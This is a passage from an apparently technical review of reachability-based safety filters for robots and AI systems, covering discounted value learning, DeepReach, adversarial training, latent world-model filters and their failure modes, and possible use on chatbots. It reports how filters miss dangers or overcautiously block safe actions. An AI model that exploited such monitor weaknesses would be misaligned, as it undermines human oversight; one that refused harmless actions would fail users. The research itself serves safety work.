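so the distance between the value and 1 shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step. That distance is 2 at the moment of failure, and therefore

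$$V_k = 1 - 2\gamma^k$$

When $\gamma^k$ drops below one half, $V_k$ becomes positive and the doomed state is classified as safe. A higher $\gamma$ delays this but slows learning, as the table shows.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Steps before failure at which a doomed state scores as safe | Updates that guarantee cutting an error to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 |

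If a car's computer chooses an action ten times a second, 7 steps last 0.7 seconds and 69 steps last 6.9 seconds. A car that needs 3.75 seconds to stop would have enough warning with 69 steps but not with 7. In Karnik and Bansal's model of text generation, each step is one token, so 69 steps cover only a few sentences.

Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe, but not the reverse. It mixes the present margin into the value, and the present margin is never smaller than the worst margin from now on, so the exact discounted value is never below the true value.

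Large margins before a small failure make this worse. Suppose a shopper has £9 to spare now and will certainly be £1 over budget from the next step onwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted value is $0.1 \times 9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$, which counts as safe one step before certain failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a similar state counts as safe 11 steps before failure, compared with 69 in the table. Designers can reduce this by capping large margins, which doesn't change the true safe set.

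### Keeping learning stable without losing accuracy

The usual solution is to raise $\gamma$ during training. A low initial value lets the estimates converge quickly for near-term dangers. Each increase then lets the program detect failures further ahead, starting from estimates that are already roughly right. In Chen and colleagues' main baseline, $\gamma$ rose from 0.9 to 0.99. The discounted solution approaches the true one as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but training that stops at 0.99 still misses failures far enough in the future.

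A stricter threshold can partly correct this. In the ±1 example with $\gamma = 0.99$, accepting only states with a value of at least 0.5 would reject any state within 137 steps of certain failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a positive threshold to allow for learning errors. However, a stricter threshold also makes the system avoid some safe states with small margins.

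Chen and colleagues point out another weakness of the usual update, which passes information about a danger back only one step at a time. Their program instead follows the system for a random number of steps, 100 on average in their main setting, and uses the worst margin along the way. After $n$ steps, it also counts its own estimate for the last state with probability $\delta^n$. The update is a contraction as long as $\delta$ is below 1. Accuracy depends on a separate parameter, $\lambda$, which sets the average number of steps, so designers can improve accuracy without making training unstable.

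In tests on simulated and real humanoid robots, Chen and colleagues report more accurate safe sets and margins than one-step learning produced. But their method measures how safe a robot is under its existing controller, so it can't be used to determine whether a better controller could have prevented a fall. It also doesn't model an opponent.

*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) obtains a contraction without a discount. The method divides the period into time slices and solves the last slice first. In each earlier slice, a state's value is at most a weighted average of two numbers: its value one slice later, which is already computed, and the value of the state the system moves to, which is still unknown. Only the unknown value carries errors from one update to the next. If the method's two step sizes are equal, the unknown value has a weight of one half, so every exact update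 at least halves the error. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solution approaches the true undiscounted value as the steps get smaller.

### Training a network on the equation itself

DeepReach, Bansal and Tomlin's method, trains a network directly on the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, so it needs no examples with known values. The network takes a state and a time as input and returns a value. During training, the method picks states at random, computes the left-hand side of the equation from the network's derivatives, and adjusts the network to bring the result closer to zero.

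Any constant lower than every margin also satisfies the equation, so training also penalises the network for departing from $V = \ell$ at time $T$. The network learns this final condition first and then gradually extends to earlier times, much as the grid method does.

The equation depends on the value function's slopes, so the network has to approximate them accurately as well as the values. A standard ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope jumps between pieces. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions in the network instead. The error was about ten times larger with ReLU and two other common alternatives.

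| Problem | Dimensions | Grid points at 100 per dimension | DeepReach training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle evades another, relative coordinates | 3 | $10^6$ | 16 hours |
| The same chase, separate coordinates | 6 | $10^{12}$ | 17 hours |
| Two vehicles evade a third | 9 | $10^{18}$ | 20 hours |
| Two cars pass a stranded vehicle | 10 | $10^{20}$ | 25 hours |

In the three-dimensional chase, the computed unsafe region had a volume error of only 0.43%. The nine-dimensional problem has one pursuer and two evaders. Engineers usually split such a problem into pairs of vehicles, but an evader that escapes the pursuer may then hit the other evader. By solving the whole game, DeepReach found states that the pairwise analysis had classified as safe but from which the pursuer could force the two evaders to collide.

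The training times are less impressive than they look. The six-dimensional chase is the three-dimensional one in different coordinates, so it has an equally simple solution. For nine and ten dimensions, there was no exact solution to compare with, and the evidence consists of example trajectories. Bansal and Tomlin don't expect DeepReach to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, but they suggest that the value functions of many common robots may have a simple underlying structure.

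### Improvements on DeepReach

Some later improvements remove errors by design. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) represents the value as $\ell(x) + (T-t)\,N(x,t)$, where $N$ is the network's output. The second term vanishes at time $T$, so the final condition holds exactly, whatever the network outputs.

Another improvement gives the network examples of state values estimated with model predictive control (MPC), a method that simulates possible action sequences and picks the best. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), researchers first used these estimates to guide DeepReach on single-player problems and later extended the approach to games with an opponent.

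Lee and colleagues compared several of these methods on three systems: a drone that moves vertically, a 13-dimensional quadrotor and an artificial 40-dimensional system. Steer2Reach, another recent method, chooses its training states adaptively. The table gives the percentage of supposedly safe states from which the learned controller failed, using each method's best training setting. The last column shows how often the boundary in a two-dimensional slice of the 40-dimensional system had the wrong number of curves.

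| Method | Drone: false-safe | Quadrotor: false-safe | 40-dimensional system: false-safe | 40-dimensional system: wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 81.38% | 3.71% | 6.60% | 58% |
| DeepReach with MPC | 1.41% | 0.14% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Steer2Reach | 2.58% | 0.20% | 2.53% | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.06% | 0.24% | 3.04% | 27% |

The original DeepReach failed badly on the drone, classifying nearly every state as safe. The drone was the only one of the three systems for which a grid solver provided the reference. On the 40-dimensional system, DeepReach with MPC had the fewest false-safe states, but it missed the boundary altogether in some slices. Random sampling hardly detects this error because the slices take up so little of the 40-dimensional space. The error still matters for a safety filter, which has to intervene at the boundary.

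Contract2Reach produced better boundaries, but they were still wrong in more than a quarter of the slices. Lee and colleagues designed the boundary test that favours their method, so independent comparisons would be useful. Their equations include no opponent, so the method can't yet represent a worst-case human.

### Training against an adversary

When an AI interacts with a human, computing the safety value requires finding the human's most dangerous actions as well as the AI's safest ones. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) does this by training two policies against each other in simulation. One controls the robot and tries to avoid failure, while the other controls the disturbance and tries to cause failure. A third network, the *critic*, learns the safety value from their games using the Isaacs equation, and both policies use its estimates to improve.

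A controller trained only against the latest opponent can forget how to handle earlier ones. Hsu and colleagues therefore keep a leaderboard of policies, ranked by playing them against one another.

The result depends on how good the learned adversary is. In the spending example, a recommendation to a user with funds of 2 and two commitments has an action value of −1, because the user may take on a third. If training never finds that response and the learned adversary keeps the commitments at two, the action value is computed as +1, and a dangerous recommendation looks safe. A weak controller facing a perfect adversary only makes states look less safe than they are. The adversary's errors are therefore more dangerous, and they are likely with people, because people's rare and elaborate responses are the hardest to find.

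The two policies and the critic also keep changing in response to one another, so training may never converge. *MAGICS* addresses this with updates that account for how each network's changes affect the others. Its convergence proof is local, so it applies only once training is close to an equilibrium. It doesn't show that training will get that close, or that the equilibrium is the true solution of the game.

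### What a trained network no longer guarantees

A finer grid reliably gives a more accurate solution. Neural networks have no such guarantee, because training measures their errors only at sampled states. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors are inevitable and make theoretical safety guarantees difficult.

Small errors can also grow. Lee and colleagues cite a standard bound for problems with a single decision-maker. If each update is wrong by at most $\delta$ in every state, and the program otherwise chooses actions perfectly, the resulting policy eventually falls short of the best one by at most

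$$\frac{2\beta\delta}{(1-\beta)^2}$$

where $\beta$ is the contraction factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 and errors of 0.001, this comes to 19.8, which is useless if margins range from −1 to 1. With a contraction factor of one half, it is 0.004, although errors can still build up from one time slice to the next. In both cases, the designer would need to know the largest error over all states, and training doesn't reveal it.

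Some methods try to bias the remaining errors towards caution. A positive error in the equation pushes the learned value above the true one and makes unsafe states look safe, so *ConDR* (2026) trains towards a solution that overestimates the unsafe region. Contract2Reach computes two estimates for each training state and keeps the lower one. Both methods make dangerous errors less likely, but neither rules them out. Statistical checks, such as those in *From Global to Local* (2026), can assign a probability to the errors that remain.

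Hsu and colleagues treat their trained policy as "untrusted" and check it while the robot runs. Before the robot takes an action aimed at its task, the program simulates that action followed by the learned fallback policy. It then computes every state the robot could reach if its movements departed from the simulation by up to a stated bound, and checks those states for collisions. The guarantee comes from this check, so it holds even if the network is wrong. Engineers can estimate this bound for a robot car by measuring how closely the car follows its model. A chatbot's designers would need a similar bound on how far a real conversation can depart from a simulated one, and none of these training methods provides it.

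## Safety values over latent states

An engineer can describe a car approaching stopped traffic by its gap and speed, and use the laws of motion to predict how both will change. Many hazards cannot be described so simply. To calculate when sweets will spill from an open bag, the engineer would need the position of every sweet, the stiffness and folds of the bag, and a rule for which combinations count as a spill. Predicting when a message will upset its reader is harder still, because nobody knows which quantities to include. But people can recognise a spill at a glance, and can often tell when a message has upset someone.

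A latent state makes it possible to use such judgements without coordinates. One network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, a second predicts how the numbers will change, and a third learns from labelled examples which lists indicate a failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) computes a safety value function on these lists. Its experiments and the later studies of how the method fails concern robots and a simulated car.

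### From recordings to a value function

In Nakamura and colleagues' main hardware task, a robot arm must handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The researchers recorded 1,300 sequences of images and arm movements. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag safely in 150 and spilled Skittles in the other 150. An existing image network divided each image into 256 patches and represented each patch as 384 numbers. The researchers then trained a world model to predict the next image's numbers from those of the last few images and the arm's movements.

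Next they labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier to supply the safety margin $\ell(z)$. The classifier should give a positive number for a safe latent state and a negative one for a failure. Training penalises it by

$$\max\{0,\ \delta - \ell(z)\}\ \text{ for a safe image}, \qquad \max\{0,\ \delta + \ell(z)\}\ \text{ for a failure}$$

where $\delta$ is a positive constant. If $\delta$ is 1, an output of 0.4 for a safe image costs 0.6, while an output of 1 or 5 costs nothing. The classifier therefore has no incentive to give a bag standing upright a larger margin than one about to tip over. Unlike a distance in metres, only the sign of this margin has a clear meaning.

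Finally, they solved the discounted safety equation by reinforcement learning on "imagined" trajectories, which the world model predicts from the latent state of a real recorded image. This training produced a fallback policy as well as a value function, without any demonstrations of how to rescue a tipping bag and without the robot spilling more sweets. In the car experiment, they cut the imagined trajectories off after 25 steps to keep them from drifting too far from the recorded data.

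The filter on the real arm allowed a movement only if the value of the predicted next state was above 0.3. With a classifier-based margin, such a threshold roughly sets how long before failure the filter can flag a doomed state. With the earlier example's margins of 1 and −1 and discount factor of 0.99, that would be up to 104 steps, or about seven seconds at the arm's 15 steps a second.

This version of the equation has no virtual adversary and averages over the possible next states that the world model predicts. Nakamura and colleagues mention that a designer could instead use the worst of several sampled predictions. Even an exact solution would offer assurance only about the robot's model of the world. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the learned parts leave their filter without a formal guarantee.

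### Tests on a car, blocks and sweets

To check the method against a known answer, Nakamura and colleagues simulated a car that drives at constant speed and has to steer round a circular obstacle. This problem has only three dimensions, so they could also solve it on a grid. A value function learned from pictures of 2,000 random drives matched the grid solution on 97.6% of states, and a network that received the car's true position matched it on 98%. Starting from 250 states where a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle, the picture-based fallback policy avoided it in 240 and the position-based one in 246.

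They then removed right turns from the training drives. The new value function classified a state as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. This error is overly cautious, but other gaps in the data cause dangerous errors.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The comparison method, SQRL, uses the same world model and classifier but estimates the risk of failure instead of the worst margin. The table shows the results from 50 starting positions.

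| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier registered a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. So the value function learned to predict failures before they happened, though the filtered arm still toppled a block in one attempt out of five. The table includes only one threshold for the latent filter, so it can't show whether that filter is less sensitive to its threshold than SQRL is.

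For the Skittles test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad task policy on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing fell out. On an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 lifts with or without it. It also overrode a human operator who yanked the closed end upwards, but allowed the operator to lift the bag by its open end.

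The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the bags as similar, while the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

### When the latent state leaves out the danger

A value function can't respond to a danger that the latent state doesn't record. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a robot arm that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax passed 72°C. With a filter trained on colour and infrared images, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With a filter trained on colour images alone, it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20, because wax at different temperatures can look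 much the same.

Kim and colleagues call this an *estimation gap*, meaning that the observations don't reveal whether the system is failing now. They measure it by the share of uncertainty about the safety label that the latent state removes,

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the label, $X$ is the observation and $H$ is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. By their estimate, colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty and infrared images 80%. Ordinary accuracy hid the problem. A simple classifier on the colour images was right 87% of the time, but mostly because safe images were far more common. Its average accuracy over the two classes was only 63%.

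They repaired the filter without adding an infrared camera to the deployed robot, by training the world model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour input. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but too early and at widely varying temperatures. On a brightness scale where 0.75 marks overheating, it intervened at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The filter with infrared input intervened at 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The extra training had taught the fallback policy to lift the pan, but the colour images still didn't show how hot the wax was.

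A *prediction gap* arises when observations show a failure once it happens but don't show beforehand that it is coming. In Kim and colleagues' second task, an arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. A camera can detect spilled rice but can't detect whether there is any in the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle and no filter, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for over half of the movements that then caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper did so once.

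Kim and colleagues addressed this by changing the predicted probability at which each filter steps in. They used the 50 recorded spills to choose this threshold, aiming to let through about 12% of similar spills. The threshold came out at 24% with the touch sensor and 2% without it. Each filter then allowed a spill in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed the movement in 30 of 50 trials and the camera-only filter in 9. Calibration made the camera-only filter about as safe as the one with touch, but it also made the camera-only filter refuse most harmless movements.

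### When the world model predicts the wrong future

Even if the latent state holds the right information, the world model may predict badly in situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car must stay out of a rectangular region that it never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted a drive into the region, the imagined car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions wrongly rates driving into the region as safe.

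Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar doesn't reliably reveal the error, because the imagined car ends up somewhere perfectly ordinary. Seo and colleagues instead check the step that led there. They train several networks to predict the next latent state from the present one and the action. The networks tend to agree on steps like those in the training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If $u$ measures their disagreement and $\epsilon$ is the most the designer will accept, the new margin is

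$$\tilde{\ell}(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the disagreement is too large. The rest of the method stays the same, so the fallback policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations in advance.

In a test where the training data contained only safe drives, the value function built on disagreement identified 95% of the unsafe states, while one based only on whether the predicted state looked familiar identified 56%. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the 95% to 43%. Seo and colleagues set the threshold using recordings they had kept out of training.

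They also simulated an arm pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. The last row of the table uses a cruder measure that doesn't separate the networks' lack of knowledge from randomness in how the blocks move.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without an uncertainty check | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
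| Latent filter with disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Latent filter with the cruder measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Disagreement gave the best overall result, but the filter overrode more than a third of the actions. Using a real robot arm to play Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 sequences that had brought the tower down. Fewer of them toppled it with this filter than with one that ignored uncertainty.

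However, networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) gave a simulated car's environment a slippery zone where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement between the networks in Seo and colleagues' method stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

After every step, Cao and Bansal's repair measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder produces from the new observation. It uses adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius based on recent errors. It then searches all the latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds.

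Suppose, for example, that the predicted next state has a value of 0.5, the value falls by up to 0.2 for each unit of distance, and the filter requires a value of at least 0.2. With a radius of 1, the lowest possible value is 0.3, so the filter allows the action. If the car enters the slippery zone and the radius grows to 3, the lowest possible value is −0.1, so the fallback policy takes over. In Cao and Bansal's simulation, the fallback policy took over early enough for the car to avoid the obstacle.

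They also tested four methods on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, using a total of 480 replays of recorded movements. When the world model received images that were 10 steps old (about two thirds of a second), their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, Seo and colleagues' filter also prevented many failures, because that movement was unlike the training data.

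Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. It becomes more cautious only after the model makes errors, so it may not help if the first error is fatal. It can also miss estimation gaps. For example, if the encoder gives hot and cool wax the same latent state, the prediction can match the observation exactly while the wax burns.

### Measuring overcaution

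In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm tests, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures when the world model was inaccurate, but it often left the robot stalled. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how much of this caution comes from the latent state. If a safe situation and a dangerous one share a latent state, a filter that blocks an action in the dangerous one must also block it in the safe one.

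Two recordings almost never produce exactly the same numbers, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. Suppose there are ten safe actions. Five are in a cell with no dangerous actions, three share a cell with one dangerous action, and two share a cell with four. The overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous action must refuse the last two cells, which contain half of the safe actions. By the same reasoning, the share of safe actions that such a filter refuses is always at least the overlap.

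They then compared three ways of using safety labels. In the first, a classifier reads the latent state of a world model trained without the labels. In the second, the labels also help train the world model. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder for safety. They tested these methods in a simulated maze where a ball has to avoid the walls and a block. The ball's sensors report its position and speed, but the block appears only in the camera images.

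Mootz and colleagues calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was dangerous in one and safe in the other.

| Latent state used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Scene pairs told apart | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
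| World model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 0% | 39% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 10% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 86% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals it could get to, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. The filter with the separate encoder reduced collisions to 7%. The other two filters reduced them further, to 4% and 1%, but stopped the ball before it reached most of its goals.

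The world model's own latent state left out the block, even though the camera images showed it. The filter using this state still accepted only about 2% of dangerous actions overall, because most of them involved walls, and the ball's position is enough to predict those dangers. But it accepted 15% of the dangerous actions involving the block. A filter calibrated on average can therefore have a much higher failure rate for one kind of danger.

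The exact overlap depends on cell size. With twice as many cells, it fell to 84–86% for the world model's own latent state and 37% for the separate encoder, so the ranking didn't change. The advantage in refusals disappeared when Mootz and colleagues allowed the filters to accept 20% of dangerous actions. They studied one maze and one world model, so a separate encoder may not be the best design elsewhere.

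### One filter for many written constraints

A value function covers one failure set, so a robot that must avoid a wine bottle in one task and a milk carton in another would normally need two value functions. Tabbara and colleagues train one network on many constraints by including the written instruction in its input. A pretrained vision-language network converts the camera images, the arm's position and an instruction such as "avoid the milk box" into a single latent state. The same scene therefore gets different safety values under different instructions, and the user can change the instruction without retraining the filter.

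In 50 simulated scenes where an arm had to place a block, it hit a forbidden object in 76% without a filter and 46% with one. The filter also reduced task completion from 100% to 40%. On a wiping task, it reduced collisions from 84% to 72%, but the share of dirt the arm removed fell from 62% to 6%. The filter worked better on a stacking task, where the instruction named the next block to grasp. With three blocks, it raised the share of scenes in which the arm followed the prescribed order from 0% to 80%.

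Tabbara and colleagues also checked whether the filter was responding to the instruction or just avoiding everything. In the placing task, a controller steered the arm towards one of two objects. The filtered arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of trials and the permitted one in 74%. With objects the filter was not trained on, the figures were 52% and 60%. The instruction made little difference with these objects, so the evidence for transfer is weak on this task. The evidence is stronger for stacking, where the arm followed the order in 82% of scenes with two unfamiliar colours.

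The user supplies the constraint in words, but the training margins came from exact distances in the simulator. For a hazard such as a spill or an insult, something else would have to determine which states are failures. Bajcsy and Fisac hoped to get these judgements from the general knowledge of language models. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on 250 images of failures and 250 of safe scenes. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95% of the safe scenes but only 56% of the failures. Several others labelled almost everything safe. Newer models may do better, but a designer would need to measure how often they miss failures separately from their overall accuracy.

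### What carries over to conversations

People appear in these experiments only as operators whose commands the filter checks. None of the experiments tests whether a filter can predict and prevent harm to someone the machine is talking to.

The mathematics applies directly to conversations, because an encoder, a classifier and the safety equation all work on lists of numbers, whether the numbers describe a bag of sweets or a chat. Language models already produce latent states for conversations, and people can label transcripts in which a user came to harm. Mootz and colleagues' overlap applies to any encoder and any set of labelled outcomes, so a developer could use it to estimate how many harmless messages a filter would have to block because its latent state doesn't distinguish them from harmful ones.

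We can only conjecture that a world model can predict people well enough. A filter trained on one brand of sweets failed on another because the bag was stiffer, and people vary in far more ways than bags do. Data on people would also be harder to collect. Nakamura and colleagues gathered examples of failure by deliberately spilling Skittles 150 times. Because researchers can't deliberately harm users, they would have to rely on past transcripts or simulated conversations.

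Distress is also harder to label than a spill because, like the temperature of the wax, it often can't be seen directly. As with the infrared camera, developers could collect the missing information during training, by asking volunteers how they felt after each message and training the model to predict their answers from the text. This might teach a chatbot which replies tend to calm people down, but if the text doesn't show how upset a user is, the chatbot still couldn't determine when to use them.

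Cao and Bansal's repair may also work less well with people. A robot's large prediction error suggests that something about the world has changed. But people often say unexpected things when nothing is wrong, so the same error signal could keep a chatbot permanently cautious.

Guarding against a worst-case person would make the problem of unfamiliar situations worse. The virtual adversary searches for rare and dangerous responses, which are the least likely to appear in the training data. If the world model predicts them wrongly, the value function may rate a dangerous state as safe. If the designer treats every unfamiliar response as a failure, as Seo and colleagues do with unfamiliar movements, the adversary can almost always find one, and few conversations would count as safe.

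## Deciding when an action is permitted

A safety value measures how safe an action is but doesn't stop an AI system from taking it. The system also needs a rule for acting on the value and something safer to do when the value is bad, both of which a safety filter provides.

### The three parts of a safety filter

Bajcsy and Fisac define a filter by three parts:

- The *fallback policy* chooses actions that aim only to avoid failure, and ignores the task.
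- The *monitor* takes the AI's latent state and a proposed action, and returns a number. The number is negative if the fallback policy could no longer guarantee safety after that action.
- The *intervention rule* lets an action through if it passes this check, and otherwise replaces it with one that does.

The simplest intervention rule is a switch. With the action value $Q$ as the monitor and a threshold $\epsilon$, the AI takes the action

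$$a = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{task}}(z) & \text{if } Q(z, \pi_{\text{task}}(z)) \geq \epsilon \\ \pi_{\text{fallback}}(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Q$ assumes the person's worst response. With an exact $Q$, the threshold can be zero. (Bajcsy and Fisac's own switch also uses the fallback when $Q$ is exactly zero, which is slightly stricter than their definition of the safe set requires.) With a learned $Q$, designers usually choose a small positive threshold to allow for errors.

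Suppose the spending assistant has a threshold of zero and advises a user with funds of 4 and two commitments. The task policy proposes a recommendation with a $Q$ of 1, so the filter allows it. The user then takes on a third commitment, and their funds fall to 2. The task policy proposes another recommendation, but its $Q$ is now −1, so the filter instead sends a warning with a $Q$ of 1. The user drops a commitment, their funds fall to 1, and further warnings prevent any more losses. With a threshold of 2, the filter would have blocked the first recommendation too.

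### Least-restrictive filtering

Control theorists call this kind of filter *least restrictive* because it overrides the task policy only when safety requires it. An ideal filter blocks only actions with a negative $Q$. It allows any action, even a poor one, if some later course of action could still guarantee safety. It may still block an action that would have turned out well with the actual user, because $Q$ assumes the worst response.

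An AI could also stay safe by always following its fallback policy, but Bajcsy and Fisac expect this would make it too cautious to be useful. The spending assistant, for example, would only give warnings.

A least-restrictive filter can let users stay close to failure indefinitely. Suppose the task policy recommends something on every turn and the user accepts each time. The filter keeps the user out of debt, but their funds soon cycle endlessly between 0 and 1. This meets the requirement as written. If the user also needs a reserve of 2, the designer has to count any balance below 2 as a failure.

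### What a weak fallback costs

The monitor has to evaluate the filter's actual fallback policy, which may be worse than the best possible one. Bajcsy and Fisac's guarantee holds for any fallback policy, provided the monitor accurately predicts whether it will succeed. But a weak fallback succeeds from fewer states, so the filter has to intervene more often.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three filter designs that rely on a ready-made fallback and compares the sets of states in which each filter leaves the task policy alone. In a car, for example, weaker fallback braking makes this set smaller. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 56.25 metres to stop if its fallback brakes at 8 m/s², but 112.5 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the filter checks once a second, it must prevent the driver from holding that speed within about 86 metres of stationary traffic with the stronger fallback,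 and within 142.5 metres with the weaker one.

### Simulating the worst case before each action

A monitor can take $Q$ directly from a trained network, or it can simulate what might happen next. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses simulation to keep walking robots safe. Earlier filters for such robots relied on simplified models that are accurate only near normal operating conditions. According to Nguyen and colleagues, these filters tend to restrict the robot's agility too much and can still fail when something disturbs the robot.

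The method trains a fallback policy and an adversary against each other, much as ISAACS does. While the robot is running, the filter repeatedly simulates games between the two, each starting with the task policy's proposed action. The filter blocks the action if the fallback policy would lose.

In the spending example, a recommendation to a user with funds of 2 and two commitments can lead to a balance of −1, as calculated earlier, so the filter blocks it. If the simulated user starts with 4 instead, takes on a third commitment and then obeys a warning, the balance falls to 2 and then to 1. The next warning leaves the user with one commitment, and the simulation can stop there because warnings will keep the balance from ever falling again. Stopping while the balance was still falling would have shown only that failure wasn't immediate.

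Hsu and colleagues' check in ISAACS covers every state near the simulated path, but a gameplay filter relies on the learned adversary to find dangerous futures, so it can pass an unsafe action if the adversary misses the worst response. The filter would also take a lot of computation in conversation. To look ten rounds ahead, a chatbot would have to generate about 20 messages, half of them from a simulated user, before sending one reply.

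### Correcting actions gradually

A switch discards the proposed action completely, which can be unpleasant for a person who is steering. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, therefore built a filter that changes the driver's input as little as possible. It chooses the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

$$Q(z, a) \geq \alpha V(z)$$

where $\alpha$ is at least 0 and less than 1. This is a control barrier condition with $V$ as the barrier function, so in a safe state the best fallback action always satisfies it.

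Because $Q$ reflects the effects of each action, the filter doesn't need the equations of motion. This let Oh and colleagues use it with a commercial racing simulator whose physics they treated as unknown.

The table compares the two designs for the car approaching stopped traffic. In each row, the driver is trying to hold 30 m/s. The filters check once a second, the switch has a threshold of zero, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

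| Gap to the traffic | Safety value $V$ | Braking by the switch | Braking by the gradual filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 63.75 | None | None |
| 100 m | 43.75 | None | 2.0 m/s² |
| 80 m | 23.75 | 8 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² |
| 70 m | 13.75 | 8 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |

The gradual filter brakes earlier and less sharply. A higher $\alpha$ makes it brake even earlier. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it would begin to brake more than 350 metres from the traffic.

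### A racing study with 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues tested both designs on 83 unpaid volunteers from Princeton University, most of whom could drive but had never raced. The volunteers used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit, with a slower Mazda to overtake. Leaving the track or touching the other car counted as a failure.

Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in one of three conditions, and five more minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 people had the gradual filter, 29 had a switch and 25 had no filter. Everyone knew they might receive assistance in that session, but not what kind. Both filters used the same learned $Q$, so they differed only in how they intervened.

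The gradual filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the switch, but its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305, where each control runs from −1 to 1). In the table, "unclear" marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Measure | Gradual filter compared with no filter | Gradual filter compared with the switch |
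|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often | Unclear |
| Collisions | Unclear | Unclear |
| Feeling of control | Unclear | Stronger |
| Smoothness, as rated by drivers | Unclear | Higher |
| Overall satisfaction | Higher | Higher |
| Lap times | Unclear | Unclear |

These results support gradual correction over switching when a person shares the controls. The comparison with no filter is less certain. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter doesn't compromise the driver's sense of control or comfort, but the unassisted group had the highest average scores for both. The differences weren't significant, but each group had fewer than 30 people, so they could still be real.

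The collision result partly reflects how Oh and colleagues chose to bound the human's actions. They did not train the filter against a hostile opponent, because such an opponent could always swerve into the car beside it, and a filter that guarded against this would never allow overtaking. The filter they trained therefore offered no guarantee against collisions, even in principle.

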